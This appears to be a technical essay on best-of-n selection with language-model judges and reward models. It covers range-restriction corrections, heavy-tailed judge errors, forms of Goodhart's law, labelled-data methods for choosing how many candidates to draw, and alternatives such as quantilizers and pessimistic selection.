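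Indirect restriction is usually mild in hiring, but it may not be in AI evaluation. Different hiring methods rarely correlate above .50, whereas the four language-model judges in *What Users Leave Unsaid* correlated at .86 to .90, though in a sample with an unusually wide range. If an old judge keeps the top 10% of answers and a new judge's scores correlate .80 with the old judge's, the new judge's U is about 1.46, far above the 1.1 that Sackett and colleagues consider typical in hiring.

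Restriction can also be substantial when a judge is only one part of the selection. In their reply to commentaries, Sackett and colleagues calculate that if three tests correlate .25 with one another, each correlates .71 with their equally weighted average. A developer who ranks answers by the average of three scores correlated this way and keeps the top 10% reduces the standard deviation of each score to .76 of its pool value. U is then 1.31, which is too large to ignore but much smaller than the 2.43 for selection on one score alone.

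### When to correct, and when to collect new labels

A developer should correct the figure if the score used for selection is on record, along with its spread in the pool. The direct formula is right if that score is the judge's own; for any other score, the developer should use Thorndike's formula for a third variable. If selection used several scores or rules, a regression that includes all of them is safer. The developer should publish the uncorrected correlation, U, and the corrected figure with its interval, so that others can repeat the calculation.

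If nobody can reconstruct how the answers were selected, as when users chose which ones to rate, the developer should report the raw figure, describe it as the validity among rated answers, and add that validity across the whole pool is probably higher. Borrowing a U from another product, or inferring one from the share of answers kept, risks a much larger error than leaving the figure uncorrected.

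New labels are the better choice whenever the corrected interval includes values that would lead to different decisions. An interval from −.05 to .78, for example, is compatible with either abandoning the judge or using it for best-of-1,000. At a U of 2.4, even 300 labels leave a margin of about ±.18. A developer can start cheaply by labelling thirty randomly chosen answers, several per prompt, and analysing them together with the existing labels. If the interval is still too wide to decide, the developer can add more.

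## Checking whether the evaluator's largest errors break the formulas

The formulas for the gain, for the correlation among the selected and for correcting that correlation all assume a straight-line relationship between the scores and what they are meant to measure. The two correlation formulas also assume equal scatter around the line. A few very large errors in the scores can bend the line at the top, where the selected candidates are, while barely changing the validity coefficient for the whole pool.

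### How much the assumptions matter

Greener and Osburn (1979), in *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, tested the correction for range restriction on data that break its assumptions. They found that even moderate departures from a straight line made it inaccurate, but quite large differences in scatter did little harm. The corrected figure was usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one when the true correlation was between .30 and .55, but it was no more accurate when the true correlation was between .10 and .25.

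*Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range* (Gross, 1982) shows that the correction can be exact even when both assumptions fail. The formula depends only on the ratio of the line's slope to the scatter around it, so it still works if the slope and scatter change in the same proportion.

The correction formulas can fail even when scores look normally distributed. Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017) tested them in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, using a sample of 1,208 Scottish children chosen by birthday from almost everyone born in Scotland in 1936. Researchers tested the children and invited them to take part again at 77. Johnson and colleagues corrected the childhood correlations among those who returned and compared the results with the correlations in the full sample. The corrected figures were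 often poor matches. They attribute this to departures from the normal curve too small to arouse suspicion in most studies, and they found much the same when they simulated selection on 42 ability tests from another study. The Scottish participants had largely selected themselves, which is harder to correct for than a cutoff on a recorded score.

### Light and heavy tails

Theoretical work on large errors usually starts from the opposite direction to the regression line, with the score as the sum of two parts:

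score = quality + error

In the simplest case, the error is unrelated to quality. If the errors' standard deviation is ε times that of quality, the validity coefficient is 1/√(1 + ε²). A judge with a validity of .50 therefore has an ε of √3, or about 1.73, so its errors vary more than the quality of the answers does.

The standard deviation does not determine how often very large errors occur. That depends on the tail, the far end of the distribution. Three kinds of error with the same standard deviation can have very different tails:

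| Error exceeds | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 49 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 320 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 1,050 |

The normal curve has a light tail, where each further standard deviation makes errors rarer by a larger factor than the last. The Laplace distribution is two exponential curves placed back to back, and each further standard deviation makes large errors about four times rarer. The last column uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail. Under this distribution, large errors become only about eight times rarer each time their size doubles.

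A judge with heavy-tailed errors is often accurate but occasionally gives a terrible answer an enormous score. An ordinary audit may not distinguish it from a judge that makes many moderate mistakes.

### Goodhart's law and the correlation at the top

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formulate Goodhart's law in terms of range restriction. They calculate the correlation between score and quality among candidates in the top α of scores and examine how it changes as α shrinks. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation approaches zero and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative.

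When quality and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero, but very slowly. For a judge with a validity of .50, it is .18 in the top 1% and .11 in the top millionth. By this definition, a weak Goodhart's law applies even to evaluators that remain useful however strictly a developer selects on them.

To separate such cases, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also track the average quality of the selected candidates:

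| Form | Correlation among the selected | Average quality of the selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to the maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to the maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to the minimum |

Normally distributed errors are benign, and Majka and El-Mhamdi show that they remain so when correlated with quality, provided that quality varies more than the errors do. A judge with a validity of .50 and independent errors does not meet that condition, but under the gain formula normal errors are benign at any positive validity.

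The two papers use "strong" differently. If strict selection ends up no better than a random choice, El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call this strong, because quality has fallen from its peak. Under the later definitions it is only weak, because quality has not fallen to its minimum.

### Three judges with a validity of .50

Suppose that every level of quality from the worst to the best is equally common, so that the best possible answer is 1.73 standard deviations above the average. Three judges each have a validity of .50 in this pool, and only the shape of their errors differs. Best-of-n then gives these gains, in standard deviations of quality:

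| Answers drawn | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

With normal errors, the gain keeps growing towards 1.73, but more slowly than the gain formula predicts. Quality has a ceiling here, so the gain must level off as it nears that ceiling.

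The exponential case comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and it is simple enough to work out exactly. Let quality run from 0 to 1:

1. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12. At a validity of .50 the errors have three times this variance, or 1/4, so their standard deviation is 1/2.
2. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution is 1 divided by its rate, so the rate is 2. In general it is √12/ε.
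3. Exponential errors have no memory. Among errors that exceed some level, the average excess is 1/2, whatever the level.
4. Quality cannot exceed 1, so every answer needs some positive error to pass a cutoff above 1. A good answer needs less error than a bad one, but once past the cutoff both exceed it by 1/2 on average. Among the answers kept, scores therefore reveal nothing about quality, and the correlation is exactly zero.
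5. The share of answers that score above 1 is (1 − e⁻²)/2, or 43%. Their average quality is .657, which is 0.54 standard deviations above the pool's average of .5.

The paper prints the rate as 1/(ε√12), which does not match a variance of 1/12. With the printed rate, the correlation would vanish as soon as the developer kept less than 92% of the answers.

Keeping the top 1%, or even the top millionth, gains 0.54, the same as keeping the top 43%. For the top 1%, the formulas with normal scores predict a correlation of .18 and a gain of 1.33. Using the actual scores in the gain formula makes the prediction worse, raising it to 2.06, which is more than even the best possible answer would gain. The earlier advice to use actual scores therefore holds only if the line stays straight.

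The judge with heavy-tailed errors has the largest gain at n = 4 and the smallest at n = 1,000. Rare, enormous errors account for much of its error variance, so its other errors are smaller than those of the other two judges, which have the same validity. A developer who compared the three judges' recovery with four answers per prompt would choose the one that does worst under strict selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why errors like these can make the correlation negative. When the chance of an error exceeding a large value is inversely proportional to the cube of that value, the errors that exceed it average 1.5 times that value. Suppose quality again runs from 0 to 1, and a developer keeps answers that score above 10. An answer with a quality of 1 needs an error above 9. Such errors average 13.5, for an average score of 14.5. An answer with a quality of 0 needs an error above 10,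 and such errors average 15, so its average score is 15. Few answers of either kind score above 10, but among those that do, the worse ones have the higher average score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if quality and errors both have heavy tails but the errors' tail is thinner, the correlation between score and quality approaches 1 among the highest scores. A pool in which a few candidates are vastly better than the rest can therefore make an evaluator more valid at the top. Answers that are only right or wrong can't provide this benefit, because their quality has no heavy tail.

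### A rule of thumb that forbids too much

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that keeping a share of candidates smaller than √(r⁻² − 1), where r is the evaluator's validity, can be counterproductive. A validity of .90 gives a limit of 48%, and a validity of .99 gives 14%. An evaluator would need a validity of .99995 to select the top 1% safely.

For a validity of .50, the rule gives 173%. That is more than the whole pool, so following the rule would mean not selecting at all, as it would for every evaluator with a validity below .71. Yet selection improves results with all three judges in the example, and even the heavy-tailed one still does better than a random choice at n = 1,000.

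The rule fails here because El-Mhamdi and Hoang intend it for errors with thick tails, especially power laws, and derive its threshold for errors that are very small compared with the variation in quality. With normal errors, no such limit exists. With exponential errors and a validity of .90, quality stops improving when the developer keeps less than about 14%, but it does not fall. The rule is a reminder that high validity alone does not make strict selection safe, but it cannot set a limit for an ordinary judge.

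### Why an extreme score can stop being informative

Gui and colleagues give a more general account for quality with an upper and a lower limit. A very high score may come from a good answer and a large evaluator error, or from a bad answer and a slightly larger error. The rarer the larger error is compared with the smaller one, the stronger the evidence that the answer is good.

Suppose half the answers to a prompt are right, and a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one on average. The averages are 1 and 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of .87, which makes the validity .50. The chance that an answer is right then depends on its score and on the shape of the errors:

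| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 88% |
| 3 | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 84% | 70% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 84% | 60% |

To score 5, a right answer needs an error of 4 and a wrong answer needs an error of 5. Under the normal curve, an error of 5 is about 400 times rarer than an error of 4, so an answer that scores 5 is almost certainly right. Under the Laplace curve, it is only about five times rarer, and the same ratio applies at every higher score. With Student's t, it is 2.4 times rarer, and the ratio keeps shrinking towards 1 as the score rises. An extreme score is then evidence that a huge error occurred, but almost no evidence about whether the answer is right.

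The theorem of Gui and colleagues follows the same logic for any bounded scale of quality, provided that the errors are independent of quality. As n grows:

- With normal errors, the average quality of the winners rises towards the best quality available, though slowly.
- With Laplace errors, it rises to a plateau above the pool's average and below the best.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the pool's average. If selection helped at some smaller n, there must be a finite best n.

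In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier calculations with log-normal errors, quality rose, fell and then rose again, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense, so the theorem implies that quality must eventually return to the average, even if the second rise is real.

That return can require a very large n. Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, but so close to normal that any decline would start far beyond n = 512. A developer who never draws that many answers can treat such errors as normally distributed.

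Mixed errors are more worrying. Suppose a judge has normal errors on nearly every answer but gives a wildly wrong score to one in 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings quality back to the pool's average. With best-of-10, a wildly wrong score appears on only about 0.1% of prompts, so nobody is likely to notice. With best-of-10,000, one appears on 63% of prompts and will often decide the winner.

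Best-of-n limits how extreme the winning scores can become, because each draw still comes from the original model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of tails that excludes power laws, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log n. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures possible in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to produce extreme scores. This limit on scores does not guarantee that quality keeps rising.

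### When bad answers have the largest errors

Normally distributed errors are safe in these results only if they have the same spread for good and bad answers. Suppose right answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. This might describe a judge that recognizes correct proofs consistently but sometimes gives a false one a very high score.

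A score of 3 is two standard deviations above average for both groups, so equal shares of right and wrong answers exceed it. Below that level, high scores favour right answers. A score of 6 is five standard deviations above average for right answers but only four for wrong ones, and wrong answers are about 110 times as likely to exceed it.For reversals of this kind, Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the n at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one:

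n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In the example this gives e², or about 7. With a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5 for the wrong answers, it gives e⁸, or about 3,000. A modest change in spread can therefore determine whether the problem appears almost immediately or, in practice, never. Accuracy may start falling before the two groups draw level, so the formula does not give the best n.

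Yano and colleagues found that real reward models gave right answers higher scores on average, but that wrong answers' scores often had the larger variance. Gui and colleagues found few reversals in their tests on public data, although the larger variance alone would suggest that reversals are common. One likely reason is that many crossover points lie beyond the number of answers anyone draws. Real scores also may not follow normal curves far into the tail.

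For any bounded scale of quality, Gui and colleagues prove that normally distributed errors of unequal size push the winners towards whichever level of quality has the largest errors. This helps if the best answers have the largest errors, but if the worst answers do, strict selection does worse than choosing at random. One simulated evaluator failed this way even though it ranked 83% of pairs correctly. In general, the most extreme scores come from the group with the heaviest tail. If the tails are equally heavy, they come from the group with the widest spread, and if the spreads are also equal, from the group with the highest quality.

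Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of their strong form along these lines. Quality has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse answers typically have larger errors. Because of this link, the average quality of the selected answers falls towards 0 as the cutoff score rises. The paper reports a faster fall when the errors' overall tail is lighter, but it compares cases at the same cutoff score. When the same share of answers is kept, the tail makes almost no difference, and the top 1% has an average quality of about .01 in every version.

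El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated something similar with a recommender system. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm and scored each with a test that underestimated how easily users become addicted to what they see. Test scores correlated at .80 with users' true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the test had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539.

### Reading the tail from a log-survival plot

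A developer can look for these problems by plotting how quickly high scores become rare. Gui and colleagues recommend using the scores of bad answers, because differences between answers of the same quality must be errors:

1. Collect many answers of the same low quality, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, and subtract from each score the average for such answers to its prompt.
2. For each score, calculate the share of these answers that score higher.
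3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score.

If the errors are normal, the curve falls more and more steeply. Exponential or Laplace errors give a straight line in the tail, and heavy-tailed errors give a curve that flattens out.

Adding a second curve for good answers shows whether errors are larger for one group than for the other. If the gap between the curves keeps widening, higher scores favour good answers more and more strongly. A constant gap suggests that the share of good answers among those selected will level off, and a closing gap suggests that it will return to the pool's average. If the curves cross and the bad answers end up on top, strict enough selection will do worse than picking at random. A single curve of all the scores cannot show this because it combines good and bad answers.

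The plot needs far more data than an audit of validity does. Among 10,000 wrong answers, the expected number with errors above four standard deviations is 0.3 for normal errors, 17 for Laplace and 31 for Student's t. An audit with 1,200 labels might include 600 wrong answers, and the expected numbers would then be about 0, 1 and 2, too few to tell the three distributions apart. The method is therefore most practical in mathematics and programming, where software can check thousands of answers.

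Combining prompts can also mislead, because if the judge's errors are normally distributed for every prompt but larger for some prompts than for others, the combined curve will flatten as if the errors were heavy-tailed. A few prompts with thousands of answers each are safer than thousands of prompts with a few answers each.

Many judges use a scale with a maximum, such as 100, so their scores cannot have a heavy tail in the usual sense. For such scales, *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among answers, uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. A capped scale does not remove large errors. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a bad answer that ranks first on an open scale still ranks first, or ties for first, on a capped one. Once n is large enough that nearly every prompt has an answer at the maximum, quality levels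 off at the average quality of those answers. The developer can estimate this average by having people rate a random sample of them.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that anyone can find the breaking point for general-purpose AI in advance. Developers cannot fully specify what they want from such a system, so they cannot know the distribution of the gap between what they want and the measure they optimize. Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and call for a principled limit on optimization.

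Whether strong Goodhart occurs depends on tails that nobody has measured for most evaluators, so the theorems do not show that it is the default. This objection is weaker for a narrow task, where experts or a proof checker can label real errors. The mixed-error result still supports part of it, because a test on a few hundred answers per prompt cannot rule out a fault that appears once in 100,000 answers. A developer who selects from far more answers than were tested is assuming something about the tail, however good the evaluator looked up to that point.

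## Finding the number of candidates at which to stop

A developer can choose n, the number of candidates, without knowing how the judge's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues recommend labelling a pool of answers, measuring how average quality changes with score rank, and using this to calculate the average quality of the answers best-of-n would select. The calculation works for any n up to the number of labelled answers per prompt.

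### From labelled answers to expected quality

If a developer draws n answers at random, the chance that all of them rank below p is pⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has a density of n·pⁿ⁻¹, and its expected quality is an average of the quality curve with these weights:

expected quality at n = ∫ Q(p) · n·pⁿ⁻¹ dp, from p = 0 to p = 1

With n = 1, the formula weights every rank equally and gives the pool's average. As n grows, it gives more weight to the top ranks, so at n = 64 about half of the winners come from above the 99th percentile.

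With K answers to each prompt, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sample the answers from the deployed model, score them and label their quality.
2. Rank the answers to each prompt by score. If several tie, give each of them the average quality of the tied group.
3. Average the quality at each rank across prompts.
4. For each n, weight rank j (counting up from the lowest score) by the share of possible draws in which it would win. This share is C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

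With four answers and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The highest-scoring answer wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the lowest wins none.

For the ten answers in the first section, this method gives an average quality of 5.5 at n = 1, 6.4 at n = 2, 7.5 at n = 7 and 7.0 at n = 10. Average quality falls after n = 7 because the judge scored answer A above the better answer B. One prompt can't show whether the judge does this regularly, so the curve should average over hundreds of prompts.

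Labelling every answer is practical when software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. If people have to label them, the developer can have the judge score 64 answers to each prompt, arrange them in random order, and label only the highest-scoring answer among the first 4, 8, 16 and 32 and among all 64. Each doubling changes the winner half the time, so this takes three labels per prompt on average. For a judge with a validity of .50, the developer could use labels for 300 prompts to estimate the change in quality between n = 32 and n = 64 to within about 0.10 standard deviations. The gain formula predicts a rise of 0.14 standard deviations.

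### A curve that turns down in its top 2%

Suppose the judge with a validity of .50 has a fault. It gives its very highest scores to answers with some feature that impresses it, such as a confident but invented citation, and these answers are only average. The developer labels a large pool and finds these average qualities, in standard deviations:

| Score rank | If the straight line held | With the fault |
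|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| .50 to .80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| .80 to .90 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| .90 to .98 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Top 2% | 1.21 | 0.00 |

The fault lowers the judge's validity in the whole pool only from .50 to about .45. An audit with 1,200 labels could easily miss a change that small.

Because the table treats quality as constant within each band, the integral becomes a short sum. The winner falls in a band that runs from rank a to rank b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. At n = 12, this puts 7% of winners between .50 and .80, 21% between .80 and .90, 50% between .90 and .98, and 22% in the top 2%. Multiplying these shares by the average qualities and adding them up gives 0.52. Other values of n give:

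| Answers drawn | Winners from the top 2% | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 22% | 0.52 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.51 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.40 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at n = 12. At n = 64 it is 0.22, whereas a judge without the fault would have reached 1.17.

The peak comes so early because the expected loss from one more answer soon exceeds the expected gain. A new answer matters only if it outranks the current winner. After n answers, the chance that the winner lies below some rank p and the next answer lies above it is pⁿ(1 − p). A thirteenth answer therefore has a 2.8% chance of lifting the winner past the 90th percentile, which adds 0.27, and a 1.6% chance of lifting it past the 98th, which subtracts 0.79. With the smaller gains from lower ranks included, the expected gain is 0.0121 and the expected loss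 is 0.0124, so the developer should stop at 12.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the quality curve rises and then falls once, so does expected quality as n increases. The developer can then stop at the first n where another answer doesn't raise expected quality. A curve that averages over different kinds of prompts may change direction more than once, for instance if easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. In that case, the developer should compare every n in the pool, or set separate caps for the two groups.

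The peak in this example is also very flat. Stopping at eight answers loses only 0.02 standard deviations and uses a third less computation. Some methods save more by varying n from prompt to prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) notes that a uniform n can waste computing power because some prompts produce a strong candidate after a few samples. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) draws answers in small batches and checks the best one so far against a threshold for acceptability. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* weighs higher scores against the time and computation needed to generate more answers. A method that relies on scores alone cannot detect when the highest scores stop indicating higher quality, so it still needs an upper limit on n from labelled data.

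### Confirming the peak on other prompts

The n with the highest average quality in one sample leads partly by chance, for the same reason that a winning answer is usually worse than its score suggests. The developer should choose n on half of the prompts and measure its benefit on the other half. If the benefit disappears on the second half, the downturn was probably noise.

A pool of 32 answers per prompt can't justify a cap above 32, even if quality is still rising at that point, because rare faults may appear only at a larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that no measured curve can rule out quality later returning to the pool's average. The estimate is noisiest at the pool's full size, where it depends on a single answer per prompt. A pool at least twice as large as the planned n makes the estimate steadier.

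### Sixty-five tests of real reward models

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues applied this method to a public dataset from 2024. Its five tasks covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 answers to each prompt. Four language models wrote the answers, and thirteen reward models scored them, which gave 65 combinations of reward model and task.

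In 59 of these combinations, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six failures all came from the programming task:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
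| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B clearly improved on a random choice and then declined, with its peak at n = 2. Skywork-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern, but its decline could have been chance. The other four judges did worse than a random choice from n = 2 onwards. They also ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so an ordinary audit would have shown that they had no useful validity on this task. These results are therefore weak evidence that good judges often fail on the answers they score highest.

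The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included a description of the function, but less often contained examples or tests. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

Whether selection helped also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. A developer who changes the model that generates answers should therefore measure the curve again, even if the judge stays the same.

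Gui and colleagues then tested whether capping n would help on new prompts. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half of the prompts, they chose the best n from that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept n at 32. Across all 65 combinations, this rule raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points over best-of-32 (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). The average gain in the six failures was 9.2 points. More than four-fifths of that gain came from the four bad reward models whose best n was 1, which means not using them to select answers at all.

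Measuring the quality of the top four answers had little advantage over a simpler test, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Each combination allowed two trials, with each half of the prompts serving once as the test, and a cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 trials. Given one of these nine and one of the others, the quality of the top four answers identified the riskier trial 98% of the time, and pairwise accuracy did so 97% of the time. With only nine cases, that difference could easily be chance. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a good first screen, but an evaluator can pass it and still misjudge the top answers, as the simulated evaluator did despite ranking 83% of pairs correctly.

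Gui and colleagues also simulated a judge with a validity of .50 and very heavy-tailed errors, for which the best n was 12. Raising the judge's validity to .95 raised the best n to 32 and reduced the later decline but did not eliminate it.

Gui and colleagues produced the reversal by removing the questions from mathematics problems, but they also changed the format by presenting the answer as if a user had written it. In a follow-up experiment, they kept the normal format and replaced each question with a note that it was missing, and they found no clear decline up to n = 256. The unfamiliar format may therefore have contributed to the reversal. This result suggests that developers should measure the curve again when they change the wording or layout of a judge's input, which they often do without repeating their tests.

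### Earlier curves and the formula behind them

The best-known measurements of this kind come from OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to observe the decline in detail but could not afford enough human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then selected answers with the smaller models and checked them with the gold model.

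The gold score first rose and then fell as n increased. For best-of-n, the researchers fitted this formula:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

R is the rise in the gold score above that of an unselected answer. The square root of the KL divergence, d, measures how far selection has moved the winners from the model's usual answers. It grows slowly with n, from 0.80 at n = 4 to 1.78 at n = 64 and 2.43 at n = 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model.

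The formula is closely related to the gain formula. If scores are normally distributed, the average winning score is about 1.3d for any n from 4 to 1,000, so the gain is about 1.3 × r × d. The constant α therefore corresponds to validity, and β measures how quickly the relationship bends away from a straight line. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the reward models grew larger. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the bend to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

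The gold score peaks when d is α/(2β). If this happens at n = 64, the formula gives 94% of the maximum gain at n = 16 and 87% at n = 1,000, and the gain returns to zero only at about n = 900,000. Under this formula, a developer doesn't have to find the peak precisely, and stopping too early loses little of the gain. The gold score declined much faster with the invented judge that had a fault in its top 2%, so a developer should check the actual curve before relying on an approximate stopping point.

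Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction in an experiment up to n = 60,000. But the formula can't hold for every n, because the losses it predicts eventually grow without limit, which is impossible on a bounded scale of quality. The gold judge may also share errors with the smaller models, since they all had the same architecture. The experiment also could not measure the difference between the labels and what people want.

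These results do not conflict with the rarity of reversals in the newer tests. Gui and colleagues had at most 256 answers per prompt, and only 32 in the public dataset, so they could not have seen declines that begin at larger numbers.

### How the safe number grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but they found no simple rule for how α and β changed with the amount of data.

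Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a stopping point. They treat the problem as choosing among candidates whose qualities follow a normal distribution, with M noisy comparisons to learn from. Two things limit the possible gain: the amount of selection, which they measure by the KL divergence, and the number of answers the comparisons can provide any information about. The gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, so further selection cannot add much once the divergence exceeds log M.

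For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so the safe n should grow as a power of the number of comparisons, M. The upper and lower bounds that Aouad and colleagues prove suggest an exponent between one-half and one, so ten times as much data would support an n about three to ten times as large. The gain grows far more slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the square root of log M by only 40%.

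Their experiment used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain achieved, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained only 80%. The results strongly support slow growth in the gain but do not establish its exact form for this model.

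The rule for n has less support, because the experiment tested how large the best gain was, not how many answers it took to reach it. The researchers also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, so part of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts. A developer who retrains a judge on more preferences can expect to select harder with it, but should measure a new curve instead of using a formula to scale up the old cap.

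### Caps and softer choices

Capping the number of candidates protects against rare faults. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so rare faults stay rare among the selected answers when n is small.

A developer can get similar protection by drawing many answers and choosing at random among those in a top band. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. Choosing at random from the top 10% makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before, however many answers the developer draws. For the judge with a validity of .50, with and without the fault in its top 2%, the rules compare as follows:

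| Rule | Most it can favour an answer | Quality without the fault | Quality with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12 | 12 times | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 times | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 10 times | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The random choice beats best-of-12 in both cases because it avoids the low-ranked answers that best-of-12 returns when all 12 draws are poor. But it requires 100 answers instead of 12. Compared with best-of-100, it protects against a fault the judge may not have, but gives up about 30% of the gain when the judge is sound.

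This rule fails if quality is poor throughout the band. The rule's expected gain is the average quality of answers in the band minus the average quality in the pool, a difference that Gui and colleagues measured for the top eighth of answers. On the programming task, answers in Starling-7B's top eighth were correct about 16 percentage points less often than average, so choosing randomly among them would have been almost as harmful as best-of-32.

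Pessimistic selection favours higher scores only to a limited degree. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give each answer a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, or zero if it falls below. A separate setting, β (unrelated to the constant in Gao and colleagues' formula), controls how cautious the rule is. For a given β, the threshold is the value that makes the average weight 1.

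Suppose four answers have scores of .9, .8, .5 and .2. With β at .1, the threshold is .65, and the rule chooses the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. With β at .5, the threshold falls to .1, and the chances become 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%. An answer's weight can't exceed a limit set by β and the top of the score scale, however rare the answer is.

In best-of-n, a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but it also gives the judge's errors more influence. Huang and colleagues prove that for some reward models this trade-off makes best-of-n worse than the best possible method, even with an ideal n. Their pessimistic rule separates the two effects, so a developer can increase n without losing the rule's guaranteed level of quality. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not show the same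 decline under the pessimistic rule.

The guarantee covers the worst case for a given average squared error, and many judges may do better. The ideal β also depends on the size of the judge's errors and on how often the model produces good answers, which the developer usually doesn't know. Choosing β therefore requires labelled data, as choosing a cap does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n with a single reward model. It describes the usual alternative, combining several reward models, as impractical because organizations typically train only one per domain.

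*Best-of-Tails* adjusts the amount of caution for each prompt according to how many answers score close to the maximum. If few do, it uses a softened form of best-of-n that gives much more weight to the highest scores. If many do, it moves towards the pessimistic rule. In tests with up to 1,024 answers per prompt, accuracy eventually fell under ordinary best-of-n and stopped improving early under the pessimistic rule. *Best-of-Tails* reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and avoided most of the decline seen with best-of-n.

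*Best-of-Tails* has the advantage of needing no quality labels for each prompt, but without them it cannot distinguish a judge that gives many high scores because many answers are excellent from one that overrates them. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores predicted failure worse than guessing, though they used a different measure of spread and could not test *Best-of-Tails* on their data. The method's estimates are also noisy with fewer than about 50 answers per prompt.

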